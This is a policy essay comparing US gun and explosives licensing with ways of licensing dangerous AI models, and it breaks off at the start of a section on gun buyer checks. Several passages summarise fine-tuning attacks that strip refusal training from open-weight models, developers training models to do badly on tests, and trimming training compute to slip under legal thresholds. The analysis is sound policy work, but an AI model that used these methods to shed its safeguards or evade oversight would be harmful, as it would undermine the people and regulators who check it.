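# Lessons from Firearms and Explosives Licensing for Licensing Dangerous AI Capabilities

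## The weapons laws and AI controls being compared

Under a licensing system, a government forbids an activity except to people or businesses that meet its conditions. The United States has controlled machine guns in roughly this way since 1934, and its present explosives law dates from 1970. In 2026 the federal government began to do something similar with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, without a statute written for the purpose. In June OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model only to customers the government had approved, which Fortune (2026) described as part of "an improvised licensing regime". The same month its rival Anthropic cut off access to two models because of what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called a rare Commerce Department directive.

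*Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024) cites an English act of 1552 that required licenses for pubs, to curb "abuses and disorders". In the article, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, uses the act to show that a license both shuts out everyone who lacks one and puts duties on whoever holds one. For the pub keeper, those duties include some responsibility for how customers behave. A gun dealer is in much the same position.

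### Persons, businesses, items and transactions

A government can attach its permission to a person, a business, an item or a single transaction. US weapons law has an example of each.

For explosives, the permission belongs to the person, who must hold a federal license or permit before receiving any. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which oversees both the gun and explosives trades, checks the applicant's background before issuing one. An ordinary user permit lasts three years. A limited permit for occasional users lasts one year and covers six purchases within the holder's own state. ATF's *Explosives Industry Newsletter* (2003) announced a $25 fee for the limited permit.

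Anyone "engaged in the business" of making, importing or selling firearms must have a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Gun Policy* (2022), but a hobbyist who occasionally sells a gun does not need one. Licensed dealers must check buyers and keep records.

Machine guns are the clearest case of permission tied to an item. A federal registry lists each lawful machine gun and its owner, so two identical guns can differ in legal status because only one is registered. When a licensed dealer sells an ordinary rifle to a member of the public, the permission covers the transaction. The dealer must query the National Instant Criminal Background Check System, a set of linked federal and state records, before handing over the gun. The system had processed more than 330 million checks by the end of 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service.

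Each arrangement leaves a gap. Checking the buyer does little to stop a straw purchase, in which someone with a clean record buys for someone without one. Licensing businesses doesn't cover private sellers. A registry omits guns that nobody registered, and a check at a store counter misses sales made elsewhere. Most weapons control systems therefore combine several kinds of permission, and much of their history consists of Congress adding requirements to close gaps left by earlier ones.

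### US weapons law from 1934 to 2002

The National Firearms Act (NFA) of 1934 was a response to Prohibition-era gang violence. Congress put a $200 tax, several thousand dollars in today's money, on making or transferring a machine gun, a silencer or a short-barreled rifle or shotgun, and required owners to register them. The tax was meant less to raise revenue than to curtail such transactions, "if not prohibit" them, as ATF's official history, *National Firearms Act*, puts it. For someone who already had an unregistered gun, registering it could mean confessing to a state crime, and in 1968 the Supreme Court held in *Haynes* that the privilege against self-incrimination was a valid defense. Congress responded the same year by no longer requiring these owners to register, but the change also left them no way to register a gun they already had. A 2025 statute cut the tax on silencers and short-barreled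 rifles and shotguns to zero from January 1, 2026, but machine guns still carry the $200 tax, and registration is still required.

The Gun Control Act of 1968 followed the assassinations of John Kennedy, Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. It covered ordinary firearms as well as weapons associated with gangsters. ATF's *Gun Control Act of 1968* lists the law's main provisions: stricter licensing of the firearms industry, a ban on sales to felons and certain other people, and the first federal control of bombs, mines and grenades.

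Two years later, Congress turned to commercial explosives in the *Organized Crime Control Act of 1970, Title XI*. Makers, importers and dealers needed licenses. Buyers needed a permit only if the explosives crossed a state line, so a person could buy dynamite in their home state without one.

In 1986 the Firearm Owners' Protection Act closed the machine-gun registry to new civilian guns but exempted government agencies. Civilians could keep and trade machine guns lawfully held before May 19 of that year, an example of grandfathering.

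The Brady Act of 1993 introduced background checks for people buying guns from dealers. ATF's *Brady Law* describes an interim stage, from February 1994 to November 1998, when handgun buyers waited five days in states that had no acceptable check of their own. The permanent rules cover all firearms. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 was part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. Under ATF's rule, *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003), everyone who received explosives from May 24, 2003 needed a license or permit, even if the explosives never crossed a state line. The act also introduced background checks on the blasters, drivers and warehouse workers who handle explosives.

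The loophole for people buying explosives in their home state stayed open for more than thirty years. Federal law still has a comparable loophole for guns, which covers private sales by people who are not dealers.

An American adult may generally buy an ordinary rifle unless something in their record disqualifies them, but other rich democracies start from a different presumption. In Great Britain, applicants must satisfy the police that they have a good reason to own a rifle, and Parliament banned most handguns in 1997, after the school shooting at Dunblane. After the Port Arthur massacre in 1996, Australia's governments agreed to require a "genuine reason" for owning a gun (self-defense does not count), register every firearm and buy back most semi-automatic rifles. The United States could not simply copy these laws, because in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) the Supreme Court recognized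 an individual right to possess a gun, though it left long-standing prohibitions in place.

### Weights, compute and hosted access

What would a government license in the case of AI? There are at least three candidates, and they behave very differently.

A trained model consists of its model weights, a very long list of numbers stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the files for anyone to download. Licensing weights means licensing the possession or transfer of these files.

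Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run models. A government that licenses compute controls the capacity to make or run a model without needing to know which model. The drawback is that chips have many uses. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against AI licensing, points out that the graphics processors used for training are also used for gaming.

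With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers. Customers send questions and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. Rules for hosted access apply to a continuing service. Unlike a gun dealer after a sale, the provider can monitor how customers use the model, refuse requests or close accounts.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, and the cost of running a finished model at vastly less. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a model than to build one. The paper also describes the leak of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, which amounts to a private version of licensing the person. It took only one careless or disloyal recipient to leak the files, and within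 a week users had posted them on several websites.

It is hard to imagine a gun permit system failing that way, because weapons control depends on physical facts about objects that nobody had to write into the law. Most of these facts also hold for chips, but almost none hold for a file of model weights.

| Property | Guns and explosives | AI chips | Files of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Every unit takes material and labor | Every unit takes material and labor, and the best chips are expensive | The first copy is expensive, further copies cost almost nothing |
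| Weight | Someone must carry or ship them | Someone must ship them, then supply power and cooling | They travel over a network |
| One holder at a time | Yes | Yes, though many remote users can share one chip | No, any number of people can hold the same file |
| Wear or consumption | Explosives vanish in use; guns last for decades | Chips fail or fall behind over some years | None |
| Factories | Most come from factories that inspectors can visit | Very few plants can make the best ones | Training needs a data center, copying does not |

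The row about holders probably matters most. When someone steals a case of dynamite, the owner no longer has it, and the police can recover it. When someone steals a file, the owner still has it and may not notice the theft. Seizing the thief's copy does the owner little good, since the thief may have made others. Registries, theft reports, recalls and buybacks all depend on each item being in only one place.

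Wear is a smaller difference between guns and AI models than it seems, because guns hardly wear out either. A model becomes outdated only in comparison with newer ones, and years later it can still help with any harm it could help with when it was released.

The chip column also needs a qualification, because a chip's owner and its user are often different people. Cloud companies rent out computing by the second, so a license to buy chips does not identify who is renting them at a given time.

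### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, noting that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should be licensed too. "We've been calling for this," Altman answered, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*. He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away. Christina Montgomery of IBM was less supportive. She said some tools might need a license but doubted that a new agency was necessary.

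Anderljung and 23 coauthors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, worked the idea out in more detail that summer. They argued for regulation on the grounds that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a released model are never fully reliable, and models spread fast. They described a license to deploy a model widely, which a developer would earn by meeting safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. They also thought a license to develop might be needed, because thieves can steal a model's weights before its release and companies use models internally long before releasing them. In either case, the government could license the activity or the company.

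Their closest precedent to weapons law was the Federal Select Agent Program, under which laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, screen their people and accept inspections. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. Catching them by monitoring data centers for large training runs, they argued, would require ever more surveillance as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models when they wrote, had taken 60 days to train on 384 chips, at what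 they estimated was a cost of under $1 million. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most, while concentrating the market in a handful of firms.

Howard argued that if the public can use AI only through a restricted service, whoever holds the full model has an enormous power advantage over everyone else, and ambitious people will do whatever is necessary to join them. Howard would regulate risky uses of AI but not AI development.

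Wheeler's objection came from experience. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses, and in Wheeler's account the holders of broadcast licenses gradually shed their public duties but kept their protection from competitors. Licensing also failed to stop pirate stations. The FCC shut down one that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" to be even easier, because free models, unlike radio frequencies, are not scarce.

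The objection about open models has held up well. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, estimates that the best open-weight model is about six months behind the best closed one and has been for several years. The prediction that there would be too many developers to police looks weaker, at least at the frontier. The strongest open models still come from sizable, identifiable companies, such as Moonshot in China. Washington set up its improvised regime in 2026 by leaning on two or three well-known firms that host their own models, without monitoring every data center.

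Altman moved away from the proposal. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, 2025). By June 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), OpenAI opposed any requirement for government approval before release and wanted more money for government testing instead. In September Altman called the voluntary federal review of OpenAI's next model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

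### Guns as an argument about AI

In 2023, people compared AI controls to the rules for nuclear plants and drugs. By the summer of 2026 they were comparing them to gun laws, mostly because of open-weight models. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) defended such models as a shared foundation for American industry, as open-source software had been. Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and more than a hundred others backed the letter. Astral Codex Ten sums up one argument made by defenders of these models as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", a line adapted from the gun debate.

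In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) of Georgetown University replies to the slogan that the same warning has not stopped governments around the world from banning guns, to the benefit of public safety, or from outlawing child pornography. The essay gives no figures for the gun bans. MacCarthy would ban only those open models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that most people get weights from a public platform such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, both of which US law can reach, and that a banned model would survive only in parts of the internet that ordinary firms avoid. MacCarthy sees the main problem as offshore and the remedy as an agreement with China.

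This seems right about ordinary users but too hopeful about determined ones. Under a gun ban, police shrink the supply by collecting guns, but deleting a file from Hugging Face doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, makes a more modest comparison that avoids that problem. Miessler notes that although handguns are available all over the world, grocery stores do not stock them next to the candy. The purpose is to make it harder to act on a bad impulse. Miessler wants open models to be as good as closed ones, and asks only that the popular models, open ones included, refuse to help with violence or hacking. Such obstacles deter impulsive people, but they would not stop a patient group with technical skills, the kind of group most people have in mind when they talk about AI and biological weapons.

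Gun-rights writers draw the opposite lesson. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* attacks a plan from the campaign group ControlAI that includes a licensing system for advanced AI, and predicts that it will fail as, in the writer's view, gun control has. The article concedes that controls might work for a short time, because hiding a rogue data center today would be about as hard as hiding a large illegal gun factory. But it expects cheaper computing to defeat them eventually, just as 3D printing let people bypass gun makers. One reader commented that even this concession went too far, since cloud companies rent capacity to anyone with a credit card.

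Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* accepts that AI is dangerous and argues on principle that dangerous technology should be spread widely, so that its good uses can counter the bad ones. It says that normalizing what Anthropic and OpenAI now let the government do to their models would be "more destructive to freedom than any gun control law".

The two camps differ on principle but are closer on the facts than they sound. Both think governments can currently regulate large data centers. They disagree about how long that will last and whether a control that stops most people, but not all, is worth having.

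Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, predicts that criminals will do serious damage with an open model and that the government will panic and ban open models. The gun laws of 1934 and 1968 have a similar history. But when Congress closed the machine-gun registry in 1986, civilians held a finite number of machine guns, which could not be copied the way files can. By the time a disaster led to a ban on open weights, the files would already be on hard drives all over the world.

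## Defining the controlled item, and products converted after sale

A law that bans or licenses open weights would have to define the models it covers. Congress defined "machine gun" in 1934, and inventors have since built a series of products that fall just outside that definition.

### Bump stocks and forced-reset triggers

Under the National Firearms Act, a machine gun is a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers weapons that someone can readily restore to fire that way, and any part designed and intended to convert a gun into a machine gun. It does not depend on the rate of fire. An ordinary semi-automatic rifle is not a machine gun because the shooter must release the trigger and pull it again for every shot.

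That left room for the bump stock, an accessory that replaces the part of a rifle resting against the shoulder. It lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth with the recoil, so the shooter's finger works the trigger at close to machine-gun speed. According to the Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), ATF concluded on more than ten occasions, under several administrations, that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. Then in October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas.

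Within days, members of Congress proposed bills to ban bump stocks, but none became law. While the first bills were still pending, ATF began to reconsider its reading of the 1934 definition. Its 2018 rule gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender the devices. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF's analysis was dubious and that only legislation would be enough.

Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks under protest and sued. ATF argued that one pull of the trigger starts a sequence that continues by itself. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a six-justice majority, answered that the trigger still resets between shots, so each shot needs its own "function of the trigger". The majority also held that the gun does not fire automatically, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward with the other hand. People can get the same effect without any accessory,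 so the majority reasoned that ATF's argument would make an ordinary semi-automatic rifle a machine gun, which ATF agreed it was not.

ATF's fallback argument was that judges should not read a law in a way that makes it easy to evade. The Supreme Court replied that this principle applies when a reading would make a law nearly useless, and the machine-gun law still covered conventional machine guns. An agency that stretches an old definition to cover a new product therefore can't rely on the law's purpose to justify doing so. States that had named the device in their own laws were in a better position. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center told the ABA Journal that most of the bans in about 15 states and Washington, D.C. would probably survive, and that those at risk used the federal wording.

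The same question arose over forced-reset triggers, with more money at stake. These replacement triggers push themselves back into position after each shot, so the shooter can fire again almost at once. ATF classified them as machine guns and told a court that the best-known model, Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15, could match or exceed the firing rate of the military's M-16. Gun Tests' *DOJ, ATF Give in on Forced Reset Triggers* cites court documents showing that the company had sold about 100,000 since December 2020. At just under $400 each, those sales came to nearly $40 million.

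The government sued Rare Breed in 2023 and tried to confiscate more than a thousand triggers and parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forced-Reset Triggers*. A month after the bump-stock decision, a federal court in Texas applied its reasoning and ruled against ATF again. The Justice Department settled in May 2025 and dropped its appeals. Rare Breed agreed not to develop a version for pistols and to enforce its patents against copycats, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration strikes deal to allow sales of rapid-fire gun modification*. In effect, the government stopped trying to classify the product, accepted one company's promises, and now relies on that company's patents to restrain other makers.

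More than a dozen states with their own bans on forced reset triggers sued to keep them out. *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they dropped the case in April 2026 because the federal government had kept a promise not to return seized triggers to those states. The Washington State Attorney General's Office added that Rare Breed had told the court it would not sell there. The same trigger is now legal in some states and banned in others.

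Even the ban on new civilian machine guns is less secure than it looks. The challengers in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) argue that it exceeds Congress's power over interstate commerce. Judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, voted 9 to 8 in November against sending the case straight to the full court.

### Guns that arrive unfinished

The Gun Control Act of 1968 has a broader definition, which covers any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. Some businesses sold kits of parts and nearly finished frames on the theory that these were not yet firearms. On that theory they needed no license, and they did not run checks on buyers or stamp serial numbers on the parts. Sellers call some of these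 parts "80%" frames, a trade term used to advertise that they fall short of the legal definition.

Police sent about 1,600 homemade, unserialized "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Supreme Court cited these figures in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), when it voted 7–2 to uphold a 2022 ATF rule applying the Gun Control Act to some gun kits and unfinished frames.

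The main example was a pistol kit named "Buy Build Shoot". An ATF tester who had never seen one before turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one, as when someone says they bought a table from IKEA that still needs hours of assembly. In the act, Congress also listed starter guns, which fire blanks at races, as weapons, and a person with no special knowledge can make one fire bullets in less than an hour. If that counts as ready conversion, then assembling the kit in 21 minutes must count too.

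The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned "combinations of parts" in its definitions of silencers and destructive devices but not in this one. Gorsuch agreed that this definition was narrower but rejected the claim that it excluded every kit. ATF conceded that it could not regulate triggers, barrels or magazines sold alone. Gorsuch left the question of where the line falls for later cases, comparing it to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed.

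In August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas, who had also decided the forced-reset trigger case, held the same provisions unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had considered only whether the 1968 act authorized the rule. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) explains that ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to decide whether someone can "readily" complete a part. O'Connor found that this leaves people guessing about when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. He also found that the provisions violate the Second Amendment, because the old gunpowder and barrel-testing laws that the government cited were meant to prevent accidents, while ATF wanted to trace guns and keep them from prohibited people.

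The injunction protects Defense Distributed, a company better known for its gun blueprints, and all current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, so anyone can apparently gain protection by joining the foundation. O'Connor's complaint about vagueness is somewhat persuasive for a half-shaped block of metal, but barely persuasive for a kit that contains every part of a pistol.

ATF had already lost a similar dispute over stabilizing braces, attachments that let people shoulder a pistol without, in the makers' view, turning it into a short-barreled rifle. In 2023 ATF adopted criteria for deciding when a pistol with a brace counts as a short-barreled rifle, and several courts blocked them. The agency proposed withdrawing the criteria in April 2026, according to Wiley's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026),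 an alert from a law firm that won one of the cases. The statutory definition remains, so dropping the criteria has left gun owners with less guidance about the same law. ATF explains in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that it will still have to examine individual guns to decide whether their makers intended people to fire them from the shoulder.

### The explosives list and its exemptions

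Explosives law combines a general definition with a list. It defines an explosive as anything whose primary or common purpose is to function by explosion, and it requires ATF to publish a list of explosive materials and revise it at least once a year. Businesses can look up familiar materials on the list, but it is not exhaustive, so a new compound that meets the general definition is an explosive even if ATF has not listed it yet. The machine-gun definition has no comparable mechanism for keeping up with new products.

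Congress left gaps on purpose. The 1970 law exempts commercially made black powder for people who shoot antique guns. Congress originally limited the exemption to five pounds per purchase and later raised the limit to fifty. The exemption depends on the buyer's intention to use the powder for sport, recreation or cultural events, and a seller cannot observe that intention.

Hobbyists buy two-part explosives as exploding rifle targets. ATF regulates the product as an explosive only after someone mixes it, even though mixing takes less time than the 21 minutes needed to finish a pistol kit that counts as a firearm. A shop can therefore sell the two parts together without an explosives license. A person who mixes them for private target practice doesn't need a license either, but a business does, and the mixture is subject to the rules for storage and transport.

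AI developers could exploit the same kind of gap. One group could publish a model that lacks a dangerous skill, and another could publish a small add-on file that supplies it. A definition limited to complete, dangerous models would exclude both.

### Conversion devices

Federal law is stricter about parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun, since it counts the part alone as a machine gun. This stricter rule has not kept the parts scarce. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* reports that the agency took 814 conversion devices into custody from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021. In a separate count, annual recoveries rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. Part of the increase may come from police learning to recognize the devices, which are small enough to overlook, but the increase is too large for that to be the main explanation.

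In October 2025 California restricted the pistols instead, passing a law, AB 1127, that bars dealers from selling certain semi-automatic pistols from July 2026. It covers pistols with a particular internal design that people can convert to automatic fire by hand or with household tools. Lawmakers had Glock's pistols in mind. Within weeks Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a redesigned series. The company presented this as a way to simplify its range, but the timing suggests that the law mattered. A precise definition gives a company whose product it covers a strong incentive to redesign that product. California used this incentive to get a safer design, even though bump-stock makers had exploited the precision of the 1934 definition to defeat its purpose. Neither the law nor the redesign changes the millions of pistols that people already own.

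Under a "readily convertible" definition, whether a product is controlled depends on what a buyer could make it do, as well as what it does when sold. To apply the definition, a regulator has to decide how much time, skill, equipment and money a conversion can take and still count as "readily" done. For guns, regulators can get at least a rough answer from the comparison with starter guns.

### Thresholds of training compute

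AI models have no physical parts like a trigger or barrel for a law to describe, so legislators have mostly defined the models they regulate by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. A developer can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross these thresholds, while ATF's eight factors give makers of unfinished gun frames no comparable way to predict whether their products will be regulated.

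Training compute is a proxy for danger, though, and developers have already found other ways to make models more capable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as an example. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it improved further when it had more time to think. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

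A worked example shows how little a developer can have to change to stay under the threshold. Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Training on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion, or 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14% of the total, for reinforcement learning, which trains the model on tasks by rewarding successful attempts. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates of 10 to 20% for the stages after the main training run.

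| | Original plan | Trimmed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 30 trillion tokens | 28 trillion tokens |
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Above California's line? | Yes | No |

The developer escapes the definition by dropping 7% of the text, and users could hardly tell the resulting model from the original. The developer could probably make up the difference by having the model use more computing on each question, which doesn't count as training. Both versions are still covered by the EU's threshold, since they exceed it nearly tenfold.

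The total also depends on which computation counts. Suppose another model of the same size wrote 5 trillion of the 28 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the trimmed plan to 1.04 × 10^26, back above California's threshold. Under the preamble to the EU act, generating such synthetic data counts as training compute. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs that have to restart, and about models that go on learning after release. Regulators can answer each question, but every answer gives a developer near the threshold another number to adjust.

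### Tests of measured capability

An alternative is to test what the model can do. A June 2026 executive order does this for its category of "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, leads development of classified tests of hacking ability, and its director decides which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

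One argument for keeping the tests secret is that developers could train a model to do badly on public ones. The questions might also reveal which attacks worry the government. The order also lets a developer ask for a determination while a model is still in development. Gun makers can similarly submit a product to ATF for an opinion, but ATF's reversals on bump stocks show that such an opinion may be worth little after a disaster.

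The order's scheme is voluntary, so nobody commits a crime by misjudging its secret threshold. If Congress turned the scheme into a licensing law with penalties, developers would have a stronger complaint about vagueness than the makers of unfinished frames, who could read ATF's factors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem with capability triggers. If finding a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Governments currently rely on developers for much of what they know about these models. A required outside test would reduce that problem but not remove it, because results depend on how hard the testers try. The same model can do much better with more thinking time, or when it works alongside other software and models, so testing it involves far more settings than testing a gun.

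### Fine-tuning as conversion

Open-weight developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have known since 2023 that people with access to the weights can undo this training with a small amount of fine-tuning, and newer methods need even less. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *A one-prompt attack that breaks LLM safety alignment*, fine-tuned models on a single prompt. The share of harmful requests that one of OpenAI's open-weight models fulfilled rose from 13% to 93%.

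Regulators who count compute would not notice someone removing a model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the trimmed model in the example, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and removing its safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that.

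These models are readily convertible by the standard applied to starter guns. Converting them is quick and cheap and can be done on rented equipment, although it takes more skill than assembling a pistol kit. A legal definition based on convertibility would therefore cover any open-weight model with dangerous capabilities, regardless of its refusals. This would be harsh on developers who had worked hard on the refusals, but it would reflect the risk more accurately than a test of the model as released.

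OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing an open-weight model in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level, and this helped persuade the company to release the original. A regulator could use this method by setting a budget for the fine-tuning and judging the resulting model. It would have to choose the budget carefully, because a well-funded group would spend more than a hobbyist and better fine-tuning methods may appear after the release, when nobody can recall the files.

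### Leaving the capability out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, but a developer can keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for a set of small models. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks and withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. That is impressive for a safeguard on open weights, but 300 million tokens is still a modest amount, since a single data-center chip could process it in less than a day for models this small. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question.

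Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data of its October release. Filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test's tasks.

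The most likely reason for the difference is that biological weapons require specific knowledge, which a developer can find and delete, whereas hacking draws on the general programming skill that customers pay for. A model that can find and fix a software flaw can probably also work out how to exploit it. If so, a license that required filtering would do more against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Moonshot's figures are also only for the model as released, and anyone with the weights can try to train it on the missing material.

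### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these definitions by regulating the company that develops the models. In their illustrative text, the law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in everything it was training, storing or deploying, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

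Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one by one, because drugs take years to develop and nothing the maker does after a pill leaves the factory makes that pill more dangerous. Regulators supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers' models change constantly, and some of the worst risks, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not properties of any model. Spending and corporate structure also change more slowly than technology, so a definition based on them would need fewer updates.

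This argument is convincing for hosted models, which stay under the provider's control. A developer that spends heavily also can't avoid regulation by trimming 7% of its training text.

The comparison works less well for open weights. Once the files are public, the developer's procedures matter no more than a drug maker's do after the pills have shipped, and users can easily alter the files, unlike pills. Company regulation could still help before release, for instance by requiring worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's. After release, the person who removes the safeguards has probably spent only a few dollars, so rules for companies spending a billion would not cover them. Rare Breed's settlement has the same weakness, since it binds one manufacturer and leaves the courts' narrow definition in place for others.

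A spending threshold also identifies the companies that lead today, whereas a model's danger depends on what it can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far above its predecessor on the hacking test, even with the filtering. If smaller companies can soon build what only the largest can build now, a rule aimed at the largest will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread well beyond the leading companies, and write of regulating such models that "we do not have any very good answer". They mention controls on possession but doubt that these would work for long without international cooperation. They would still want to supervise the leading companies, whose newest systems could pose risks nobody had seen before.

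They worry less about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, a sham would be easy to spot. The wording of the spending test could cause more trouble. Their sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building systems that reason about as well as a typical person, so a large technology company could dispute which of its projects count. But a company spending ten times the limit would gain nothing from that argument, and the leading developers spend far more than $1 billion.

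SB 53, which California enacted less than three months after the paper appeared, combines the approaches. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a combination might be a sensible intermediate step. It spares small companies the heaviest duties, and it addresses the subsidiary trick by counting affiliates' revenue. But a rich company can still avoid the law by staying just under the compute threshold, and a company with little revenue can release the weights of a very large model while facing only the lighter duties.

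## Vetting buyers and users

In the United States, the government usually decides within minutes whether someone may buy an ordinary gun, and the sale can go ahead if it takes too long. A buyer of explosives has to wait for ATF's approval, and a British rifle owner has to give the police a reason for each gun. During 2026, AI companies built their own versions of these checks, mainly for customers who test computer security or do research in biology.

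### The American gun check

A buyer at a gun store shows photo identification and fills in an ATF form with questions about criminal convictions, restraining orders, commitment to a mental institution and other disqualifications. Lying on the form is a felony. The dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI, or in some states to a state agency, which searches linked databases and answers "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". The dealer doesn't see the records behind the answer.

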